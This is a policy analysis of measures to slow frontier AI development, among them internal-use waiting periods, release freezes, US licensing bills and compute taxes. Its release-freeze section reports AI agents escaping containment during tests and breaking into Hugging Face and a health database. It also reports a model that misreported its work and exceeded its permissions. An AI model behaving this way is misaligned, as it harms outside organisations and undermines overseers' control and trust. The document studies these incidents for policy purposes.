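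A hash cannot detect improvements that leave the parameters unchanged. A company could turn an approved model into a more capable AI researcher by giving it better software tools, letting it compute for longer on each problem or running thousands of copies together. Regulators could test the whole system instead of the model by itself, but they would have to repeat the tests whenever the company changed its tools.

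Companies could also exploit the distinction between capabilities research and other work. Amodei's rule restricts only research that makes future models more capable, so a company could use its newest model to write ordinary software or do safety research. But software that makes chips run faster also frees compute for experiments, and much safety research makes models more useful. Since Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, staff would have to make this distinction constantly.

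The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make this distinction by examining what a model is doing. It would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. annawang's rule is easier to check because it bars all internal use except safety testing until the wait is over. An auditor who found the new model writing any production code would know the company had broken the rule. Until the wait ended, the company couldn't use the model for work such as accounting and customer support, or for safety research beyond testing. In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one named checkpoint early, for example to counter another model that was already doing damage.

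The rule would also have to cover a developer's use of other companies' models. If Anthropic released a model to the public on the day it finished training, its own researchers would have to wait before using it for AI research, but a rival could buy access and do so immediately. A law could prevent this by applying the wait to any frontier developer that used the model, whoever built it.

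## Withholding release while training continues

Under a release freeze, a company may not offer new models to the public, but it may keep training them and using them internally. Models already on sale usually stay on sale. A training moratorium restricts training instead, so a company under one could still release a model it had already finished. Amodei's waiting period, by contrast, would let a company sell a new model immediately while its own researchers waited to use it.

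### Which harms a freeze can prevent

A release freeze works best against harm that occurs only when customers use the model. Criminals cannot use a new model to hack a bank if nobody gives them access, and employers cannot replace staff with it. felipecalerof's advice to act at the stage where the harm arises therefore favours a freeze in both cases. A freeze protects less against job loss, because employers can keep finding new uses for existing models. The developer could also use the withheld model to do the work itself and sell the results, such as finished software.

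Other dangers arise before release, once a company has trained a model. Someone can steal it, it can do damage during testing, and researchers can use it to develop a successor. Theft is a practical concern. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

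| Harm | Release freeze | Training moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | Blocks it for new models | Allows it with any finished model |
| Job loss | Limits it to what existing models can do, unless companies sell the work of new ones | Limits it to what finished models can do |
| Theft of a new model | Does not prevent it | Prevents it, because there is no new model to steal |
| Accidents in testing | Does not prevent them | Prevents them only for models not yet trained |
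| AI-driven research | Does not prevent it | Leaves researchers with existing models |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested on their hacking ability, and no customer had asked them to attack anyone. Two OpenAI models had escaped containment and reached the open internet, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI did not discover that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

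Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that an experimental OpenAI model also got into an Australian health system's database. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. Johnson (2026) writes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also escaped internal test environments.

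A release freeze would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. It might make such accidents more common if companies used the extra time to run more tests of dangerous abilities. A ban on training alone would not necessarily have helped either, because the agents were being evaluated. OpenAI's halt in September also covered evaluations.

### Four cases

Regulators and companies have withheld AI models from release for very different reasons, and only one of these decisions limited what the developer could do with the model internally.

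| Case | Who decided | What stopped | What continued | How it ended or stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Italy's data protection authority | ChatGPT in Italy | ChatGPT elsewhere; development of new models | OpenAI restored access after four weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | A public release planned for October | Other releases; further training from the same base | OpenAI gave no new date |
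| Anthropic's hold, November 2026 | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models; full internal use of one model | Sales of existing models; smaller-scale research | On hold until Anthropic improves its safeguards against misuse |
| EU AI Act, since August 2026 | European Commission | A model's sale in the EU, if the Commission orders it | Training; sale elsewhere | The power is in force |

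The Italian authority acted on 30 March 2023, eight days after the open letter. It ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, citing a leak of users' data, the lack of a legal basis for collecting personal data to train the model, and the lack of an age check. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored access on 28 April, after explaining more clearly how it used personal data, letting Europeans object to the use of their data in training and adding an age check. The order concerned privacy, not the model's capabilities, but a single regulator had taken a leading AI product off a national market within days. (People could still reach it through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location.)

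OpenAI's decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra came much later in the process than a training ban would have. The release was only days or weeks away, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. In tests, the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done. It also started tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permissions and stopping it from lazily giving up at obstacles. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy but overstepped its permissions.

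On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra but set no new release date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. OpenAI kept the model and planned to use its base for more reinforcement learning and for new GPT-6 models, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), which draws on The Wall Street Journal. The company's training halt at the time did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra. One day after shelving it, OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model less powerful than GPT-6 Astra, as Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie un model de inteligență artificială low-cost* reports.

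Customers lost one product while the research behind it continued. Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company too, but that "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar". A higher bar for release makes sense if the main worry is harm that customers might cause or suffer. It makes less sense for this model's faults, because a system that exceeds its permissions can also do harm on the developer's own network.

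Anthropic's reason for withholding its models fits a release freeze better. Amodei wrote that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" because its misuse classifiers, automated filters that look for dangerous requests and answers, were not good enough. These filters mainly guard against misuse by customers, so it was reasonable to delay release while improving them. Anthropic also went beyond a pure release freeze by limiting internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring.

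Some headlines confused this hold with Anthropic's pretraining delay. Rojas (2026) explains in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay leaves current models available. The hold concerns models that Anthropic could otherwise have launched. According to its *Announcements*, Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei's essay, so the hold either began after that date or did not cover them.

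The European Commission can now impose a similar hold. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks, test their models against attack, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, as Business Standard summarises. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by making a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can first open talks with the developer and make any promises binding. A developer that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before release, as they would under a licensing law, so the Commission may have to act after people have started using a model.

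### Lost revenue and freed compute

A release freeze could slow training indirectly, because companies pay for chips and staff partly with revenue from new models. But it could speed up research for a while if companies gave their researchers the chips that would have served customers.

Suppose that a company has 100 units of compute and uses 66 for capabilities R&D, the share in Dean and Larsen's example. Customers use the other 34. A freeze halves customer use, and the company moves the 17 freed units into R&D, which rises to 83. Without the freeze, the company's total compute would have tripled each year. With less revenue, it only doubles. After t years, R&D compute is

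66 × 3^t without the freeze, and 83 × 2^t with it.

| Time since the freeze began | R&D compute without the freeze | R&D compute with the freeze | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 66 | 83 | +26% |
| 6 months | 114 | 117 | +3% |
| 1 year | 198 | 166 | −16% |
| 2 years | 594 | 332 | −44% |

In this example, the freeze speeds up research for about seven months and slows it after that. Over the first year, the two effects roughly cancel out. A six-month freeze would therefore have given researchers extra compute by the time it ended, but left the company with fewer chips than it would otherwise own.

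A freeze on new models alone would probably reduce customer use by less than the assumed half. Many customers would keep using and paying for the older models, so the company would free fewer chips and lose less revenue. An order that removed existing models from the market, as in Italy but worldwide, would free many more chips and lose the company much more revenue.

There is some evidence that holding back models costs money, but little that it slows later training. Amodei called Anthropic's delays to commercial release and internal deployment "costly", and OpenAI said its September halt hurt it competitively, though that was mainly a halt to training and evaluation. Investors did not seem worried about Anthropic's sales, since its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The rise is hard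 to interpret because Amodei announced several measures at once and rumours about a breakthrough in breaking encryption had circulated over the weekend. In any case, Anthropic had just sold shares to the public and could pay for training even if it lost some revenue. It was worth around $1.3 trillion at the time, according to Scripps News (*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

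The evidence that freed compute moves into research is weaker still. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's account of its hold shows where the chips went. Anthropic did move staff the other way, from building models to safety work, but that is little evidence of how it used its chips, and it made the move by choice, when it wanted to slow down. A company that withheld a model under a legal order might use its resources differently.

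Researchers would have uses for spare chips. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 graphics processors at its Texas site and, for the first time, gave other models a significant role in supervising the training. A government could prevent spare chips from shifting to research by combining a freeze with the AI Futures Project's minimum share for customers, since the company would have to leave idle any reserved chips that customers did not need.

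### What outsiders can see

A freeze on public release is easy to check because customers, journalists and competitors would notice a widely sold new model within hours. But internal use leaves few public traces. OpenAI did not reveal that it had resumed training until three weeks later.

Outsiders may not know what a withheld model can do. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had helped develop an algorithm that lowered the company's confidence in two standards meant to protect data from future quantum computers. Anthropic and independent cryptographers said the method posed no practical threat to current systems. Still, the result and Anthropic's decision to publish it mattered to anyone who relies on those standards, whether or not they could use the models.

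Limited releases are harder to classify. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations in its Daybreak Access programme and kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. If a law did not count this as a release, a company could sell a model privately to many customers. If the law did count it, security teams could not use the model to repair their systems before attackers got something similar. A law could allow limited access but cap the number of outside organisations and require the company to identify them.

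A freeze also creates a large overhang in released capability, because training continues at full speed while the public keeps using old models. If the freeze lasts a year and then ends suddenly, people get a year's progress all at once. In 2023 Altman argued for deploying increasingly capable models gradually, so that society could adapt and policymakers could respond. Releasing the withheld models in stages would make the change more gradual, but a company with a backlog of better models would have a strong commercial reason to release the best one first.

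### Published weights cannot be recalled

A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, as OpenAI did in Italy, and switch it on again later. If a developer has published the weights, the Commission could order it to remove the download page, but people who had already copied the model could keep running it, share it and train it to ignore its safeguards.

A government that mistakenly blocks a harmless open-weight model can allow it a month later, with only a month's use lost, but it cannot recall a dangerous model once the weights are published. This favours waiting longer before developers publish weights than before they offer the same model through a service they control. A freeze on open weights also has to be in place before publication, whereas the Commission can still withdraw a hosted model after release. A thief could publish a withheld model too, so even a perfectly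 enforced freeze depends on the developer's security.

Developers in other countries could shorten the protection a freeze provides by releasing similar models. Amodei estimates that Chinese developers are six to 12 months behind American companies. If American companies withheld their models but Chinese developers published the weights of similar ones after that lag, the freeze would delay misuse by about that long. Defenders could use the time to fix their systems, especially if they had early access to the withheld models.

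## Licensing bills: federal approval before training or release

A licensing law requires a developer to get official approval before it trains or releases a covered model, so the developer has to wait even if officials do nothing. The EU's AI Act doesn't work this way. Several of the blueprints that cap compute also include licences for large training runs below the cap. Most proposals in the US Congress are weaker. None of the three main bills would require approval before training, and only one would let an official block a release outside an emergency.

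### How review time becomes delay

Licensing can slow development even if nobody intends a pause. A company has to prepare documents and test results, and then may have to wait for an available reviewer. The reviewer may refuse the license or set conditions that take months to meet, such as better security. Some companies will decide that applying is not worth the time and money, which leaves the others with fewer competitors to stay ahead of.

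The effect depends on where the review falls. Suppose that a developer produces a new generation of models every six months and starts each one as soon as the last is finished. If a 90-day review has to come before each training run, a generation takes about 270 days instead of 180:

pace = 180 ÷ (180 + 90) ≈ 67%

The pace falls by a third. If the same review comes before release, the developer can train the next model while officials examine the finished one. The public gets each model three months late, but the developer's internal progress does not slow.

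| Rule | Models trained after three years | Models released after three years |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 6 | 6 |
| 90-day review before training | 4 | 4 |
| 90-day review before release | 6 | 5 |

This assumes that the developer cannot apply early. If it could apply for its next run 90 days before finishing the current one, the review would overlap with the current run and not slow the developer down. A regulator could prevent early applications by requiring each one to include test results from the finished model.

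| Delay before training that does not overlap | Days per generation | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Half of a 90-day review | 225 | 80% |
| A 90-day review | 270 | 67% |
| A 90-day review and 30 days of preparation | 300 | 60% |
| A 90-day review after six months in a queue | 450 | 40% |

A long queue could form quickly. If an office can finish 8 reviews a year and companies submit 12, the backlog grows by 4 a year. After one year, a new application would wait six months for its review to begin, however safe the model is.

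These figures overstate the loss of capability, because developers can keep running experiments while they wait and then train with better methods. But a review of fixed length slows development by a larger proportion as AI development speeds up. If model generations came 90 days apart, a 90-day review before training would halve the pace.

### S. 2938: compulsory tests without a pass mark

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in the US Senate in September 2025. The bill covers "advanced" AI systems, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a programme of classified tests. Testers would try to break a system's safeguards with at least the skill the department expected of real attackers. Developers would have to hand over code, training data, model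 weights and training details on request, and would get a formal report on the risks.

Nobody could deploy an advanced system without taking part. Deployment means giving anyone access to the system outside the developer's custody, expressly including through open-source releases. Otherwise, a developer that gave its weights away might have argued that it had not put a product on the market.

The bill does not count internal use as deployment, but the duty to take part starts before deployment, because the bill defines a developer to include anyone who takes steps to begin a training run. A company that trained a covered system and refused to take part would owe at least $1 million a day, even if it never released the system. Over a year, the minimum fine would be $365 million, roughly two to four times the cost of renting the chips for a 10^26 run at 2024 prices.

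A company that does take part can release its model even if the tests find serious dangers. The bill sets no pass mark for the tests and no deadline, and it gives the department no power to refuse a release. The department could still delay a release by asking for more material, since a developer that had not supplied it would be breaking the law. How much delay this caused would depend on how the department used that power.

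The bill is better understood as preparation for a licensing law. The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment, with recommendations on licensing and on automatic monitoring of AI hardware. It would also have to develop options, possibly including nationalisation, for preventing or managing superintelligence. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

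### S. 5616: a veto over release

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, S. 5616, is an older bill that comes closer to requiring a licence. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced it in the US Senate in December 2024. It has the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and covers both general-purpose models and models designed for fields such as biology or hacking, if people in the United States can use them.

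A new office in the Department of Commerce would design a test for these models. The developer would run the test itself and send in the results before release. The head of the office could then open a review and forbid the release if the developer had not done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. Anyone who knowingly deployed a forbidden model could go to prison for up to ten years.

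The office would have 90 days to review a model and five more to announce the result. A developer that was refused could ask for a second review and appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, and each step could take another 90 days. If the developer did both, the process could take about nine months for one model, not counting the time needed to fix the problem. The 90 days would start only when the office accepted the developer's notice, so notices could pile up at an overloaded office before the review period began.

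S. 5616 still falls short of a full licence. It forbids the release of a model that the office has already prohibited, but it does not expressly require the developer to wait during a review. The Commerce Department could close this gap by setting timelines in regulations. Otherwise, a developer could file its notice and publish the weights on the same day, and the office could not recall them if it later prohibited the model.

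The office also could not require tests for any other kind of risk. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model overstepped its permissions. Officials could have blocked it under S. 5616 only by treating that fault as a cyber risk.

### The FRONTIER Act: licences for the auditors

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives as H.R. 9925. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Larger developers have more duties, and each group in the table also has the duties of the groups above it.

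| Developer | Size over the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any size | Publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor each year; report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed assessor that reports at least every six months |

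The bill would require a large developer to register before it could "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model. To register, the developer would only have to name its owners and contacts and pay a fee. Registration would differ from a licence because officials could not refuse it on the grounds that the developer's model was dangerous. The licences that the bill creates would go to the private organisations that assess the largest companies.

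These assessors could recommend changes but could not stop a model. They would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if they found an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that one incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. An order would also apply to later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs.

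Of the three bills, only the FRONTIER Act would let an official stop training, and only in an emergency. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), no federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. The text explicitly applies this limit to the president, so the bill would remove some emergency options as well as add one.

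Licensing requires a developer to wait for official approval, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets it proceed until the Secretary orders it to stop. At a hearing, the Secretary must show that the evidence supports the order. In the worked example, the developer would lose no time unless an emergency occurred.

| | S. 5616 (2024) | S. 2938 (2025) | FRONTIER Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage starts at | 10^26 operations, if people in the US can use the model | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations; more duties for larger companies |
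| Before training | No approval | No approval, but the developer must take part in the programme | No approval; large developers register |
| Before release | Test the model and notify the office | Take part in the programme | Publish a report |
| Who can say no | Head of the review office | Nobody, if the developer takes part | Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency |
| Main penalty | Up to $1 million a day; up to ten years in prison | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day; up to $10 million a day and ten years in prison for defying an emergency order |

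Other recent drafts also rely on emergency powers. Anthropic has shared a bill with members of Congress under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it excludes incidents during structured testing, although the Hugging Face break-in, which came to light two days before the bill, happened during a test. The main exception is Representative Pramila Jayapal's outline for federal charters, which would require approval before the release of high-risk systems. She has not yet introduced it as a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's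 *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

### Audit and disclosure laws in the states

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws (SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, respectively) that cover disclosure, audits and incident reports. A company could break one of these laws by concealing an incident, but it does not need state permission to start training or release a model. An audit may persuade a company to wait, but the company makes that decision. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors list all three state laws among those the act would override.

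Even bills of this kind meet strong resistance. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026 the White House called it "unfixable", and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in these areas. The ban expressly covers any state requirement for approval before training or release that is meant to reduce catastrophic risk. Trahan has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand, which might allow states to require such approval.

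### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses, as S. 5616 did in January 2025. S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee when Hawley introduced it, and he would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

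The FRONTIER Act was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that month that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Obernolte still hopes to pass one of the summer's AI bills before January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). But he may mean a different bill, because the one Vedomosti describes would give a standards centre $100 million a year, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced would not.

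Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. She published an outline on 19 November, but the bill's text had not appeared a week later. On the same day, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced another forthcoming bill, with federal safety requirements and an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

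The new majority's best-developed plans therefore strengthen audits and emergency powers rather than introduce licences. Even these would be hard to pass, because Democrats have fewer than the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster and President Trump could veto a bill. In June he signed an order for federal reviews of new frontier models, but Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call describes the reviews as voluntary. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees openings for bipartisan bills but thinks divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

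### Would reviewers make AI safer?

A delay makes a model safer only if someone finds the problems and the developer fixes them. A review has an advantage over a waiting period alone, because officials must examine something before they decide. But a review before release comes too late to prevent accidents like the break-in at Hugging Face. Officials who review a model before training could require better security in time, although they would have to judge the model from the developer's plans and earlier models. A careful licensing law might need both reviews, which would add to the delay.

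Governments may not find enough qualified reviewers. S. 5616 would authorise $50 million for its office and allow up to 50 staff hired outside the usual civil-service rules, plus at least one person on loan from each of eight agencies. If each review occupied ten of those 50 staff for 90 days, they could complete about 20 a year. Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. At that rate, a company would release about 40 models a year, and if all of them crossed the threshold, reviewing them would take twice the office's capacity.

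The FRONTIER Act would shift this work to private assessors, and government auditors would report each year on whether there were enough of them and whether they were independent of the AI industry. A shortage of assessors would delay the checks while development continued, because the largest companies would not need an assessor until a year after the Commerce Department had licensed one with room for a client. Under a licensing law, companies have to wait when there are too few reviewers.

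An overworked office may also start approving everything, since a company with a finished product will complain as soon as officials refuse it, while a mistaken approval may do no visible harm for months. S. 5616 would let the office skip the review. The office would have to publish the number and results of its reviews in a yearly report to Congress, which would help show whether this was happening, though a high approval rate could also mean that companies had learned to submit only well-protected models.

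Private assessors would have an incentive to be lenient, since the companies they assess would choose and pay them. The Commerce Department could order a repeat assessment, and it would have to revoke the licence of an assessor whose approved models turned out to have inadequate safeguards. But the bill would protect assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Assessors would also have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, a standard so loose that two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions.

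Another concern is that established companies will capture the licensing system. While officials review a new model, an established company can keep selling its old one, but a newcomer with only one model earns nothing. A threshold of 10^26 operations spares small firms, which cannot afford a training run that size, but it does not help a newcomer that has raised the money to compete. S. 5616 opens by stating that new rules should not keep newcomers out, but it gives them no faster route to approval. A regulator could review first-time applicants first. There is little sign so far that the leading companies want licensing as a barrier to competitors. Anthropic's draft bill would make it harder for officials to block a model than either S. 5616 or the FRONTIER Act would.

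### Staying under the threshold and splitting the work

A developer could avoid all three bills by stopping training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, 1% below the threshold. The lost compute would hardly affect the model. As with MIRI's ceiling, better methods would also make models from exempt runs more capable every year.

The technical body MIRI proposes could lower its threshold, but the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department only raise the one it oversees. S. 5616 would require the department to recommend threshold changes to Congress at least every two years, based on what models could do.

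A developer could also divide the training. If one company pretrained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and another added the same amount of reinforcement learning, the FRONTIER Act would add the two together and cover the result. But its definition does not mention the compute used to write synthetic training data. A company could therefore train a huge model for internal use and release a small one trained on its outputs. The rules would cover the huge model but require no report for the small one. A company could also build a product from several specialised models, each just under the threshold. A regulator could respond by counting models that work together as one system, much as MIRI counts networked chips as one cluster.

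Splitting the company is harder because the FRONTIER Act adds up the revenue and spending of affiliates. However, its definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, excludes a subsidiary that the company owns directly. This looks like a drafting mistake that Congress could easily correct.

The size test has a more serious gap, because a company counts as large only if it exceeds the limits on both revenue and spending. A laboratory could spend $20 billion on AI development, sell nothing and never have to register or hire an auditor. Anthropic's framework would cover such a laboratory, because it applies to developers of very large models that exceed either $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in research spending.

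## Raising the cost: compute taxes and strict liability

Taxes and liability rules make it more expensive to develop a risky model but leave the decision to the developer, whereas a licensing office can refuse permission. A company that trains or sells a risky model keeps the profit while other people bear part of the risk, so it takes more risk than it would if it had to pay for all of the risk itself. Economists call the part that falls on others an externality. A tax makes the company pay for it in advance, while liability makes the company pay after someone has been harmed.

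If an hour on a chip costs $2 and causes $1 of expected harm to outsiders, a $1 tax makes the company give up any use worth less than $3 an hour to it. The tax stops only the uses whose benefits are smaller than their full cost, including the harm to outsiders.

### When a tax works better than a cap

A tax suits gradual harms such as job losses because the rate doesn't have to be exact. If the government sets it slightly too low, companies deploy slightly too much AI and slightly more people lose their jobs. But if danger begins suddenly at a certain size of training run, the same small error could let a company exceed that size. At 2024 rental prices, a run of 10^27 FLOP would cost roughly $1 billion to $2 billion. A 100% tax would double that, but a company that expected to earn $10 billion from the model would pay it. An enforced cap would stop the run however much the company was willing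 to pay.

A tax makes companies' costs easier to predict than a cap does. But felipecalerof notes that a tax could favour the wrong uses. If the main worry is AI that speeds up AI research, the companies willing to pay most for compute may be the ones doing that research.

### A progressive tax on R&D compute

His plan would put a tax below the hard cap on R&D compute. Small developers would pay nothing, and above a threshold the rate would climb until a company reached the cap. He gives no rates, but suppose the cap is 100 units, the first 40 are tax-free, the next 30 carry a 50% tax and the last 30 a 200% tax. A company at the cap would pay an average rate of 75%. Its last unit would cost three times the normal price, so it would drop any experiment not worth that much.

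To see how much time a tax gains, take a company with a fixed budget and a single rate of 100%. The tax halves the compute the company can buy. If compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year, the delay is

delay in years = log(1 + tax rate) ÷ log(yearly growth) = log 2 ÷ log 5 ≈ 0.43,

or about five months.

| Tax on compute | Share of the untaxed amount the company can buy | One-off delay |
|---|---|---|
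| 3% | 97% | 1 week |
| 10% | 91% | 3 weeks |
| 100% | 50% | 5 months |
| 400% | 20% | 1 year |

After that, compute grows as fast as before but stays five months behind. To keep slowing growth, the government would have to keep raising the tax. Holding growth to a doubling each year would take a rate of 150% after one year, 525% after two and about 1,460% after three.

Assuming a fixed budget overstates the delay, because companies will pay more for compute as better methods make each unit more valuable. If the company responds to the 100% tax by raising its budget by half, the delay shrinks to about two months, and if it doubles its budget, there is no delay.

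felipecalerof sees some advantage in this erosion, because it releases pressure that would build up behind a fixed cap. If a government repealed the 100% tax, the same budget would buy twice as much compute, whereas three years under a fixed ceiling could end in a 125-fold jump. But the brake also eases as AI becomes more valuable, which is probably when a slowdown matters most.

A cap-and-trade system, which some governments use for carbon emissions, would cap total compute and let companies trade permits to use it. felipecalerof thinks this fits AI poorly. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, but a computing operation used for frontier research carries a different risk from one used at a start-up. Frontier developers could outbid everyone else for permits, so the risk might rise even if total compute stayed the same. A regulator could require more permits for riskier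 work, but it would first have to estimate how much riskier each kind was.

### Taxing the use of capable models

To counter mass unemployment, felipecalerof would tax the use of finished models. He rejects a flat tax on every token because it would fall equally on AI that helps people do their jobs and AI that replaces them. It would also do little about catastrophic risk, which he thinks comes mostly from models becoming more capable rather than more widely used. A flat tax could slow research only indirectly, by leaving companies with less revenue to invest.

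He would instead make the rate rise with a model's capability, assuming that more capable systems are more likely to replace workers. He is unsure about this and wants governments to check it first. If job losses rise with the amount of AI use, he would accept a flat tax, and if AI is not replacing workers, he would have no tax.

Regulators would also need a measure of capability, and compute per query is an imperfect one. Open-weight models limit how high the tax can go. If a task costs $10 on a hosted model and $14 on a comparable open model the customer runs itself, a tax above 40% will drive the customer to the open model.

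### Tax bills in Congress

The tax proposals now before Congress aim mainly to raise money. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar and two other Democrats introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) as H.R. 10044. Large AI companies would pay a tax on either the value of their tokens or their AI revenue, whichever tax was larger. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the rates would start at 2% of token value and 3% of AI revenue while unemployment was 5% or less, and rise with unemployment. The money would pay for public jobs.

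The bill's sponsors say in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) that a company deploying an open-weight model would pay the tax itself if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. Tax officials would then have to determine why the company had used the model.

Senator Ron Wyden wants a low single-digit tax on the gross receipts of data centres. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) expects construction to continue. That seems right, since in the example above a 3% rise in the price of compute would delay growth by about a week. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for a tax on the energy data centres use (Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

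Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would go much further. It would require AI companies with revenue above $200 million to make a one-time transfer of half their equity to the government, according to *Sanders Proposes AI Equity Tax to Fund Payments for Americans* in The Trusted Professional. This would cost shareholders far more than the other taxes, but it would not make the next training run more expensive, because the companies would owe the same however much compute they used. Fear of a second transfer might still deter investors.

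Gordon and Patel explain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* why it is hard to slow AI and raise money with the same tax. A tax that sharply reduces the use of AI leaves little to tax, so a tax that raises a lot of money has probably not slowed companies much. A tax on training compute also collects less as training becomes more efficient.

### How strict liability works

In most American lawsuits over AI, the victim would have to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares this to a road accident. A court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Similarly, a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards might fail.

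Under strict liability, someone who blasts rock with dynamite or keeps a tiger has to pay for any resulting injuries, however careful they were. Weil wants the law to treat frontier AI the same way. Victims would still have to show that the AI caused the harm.

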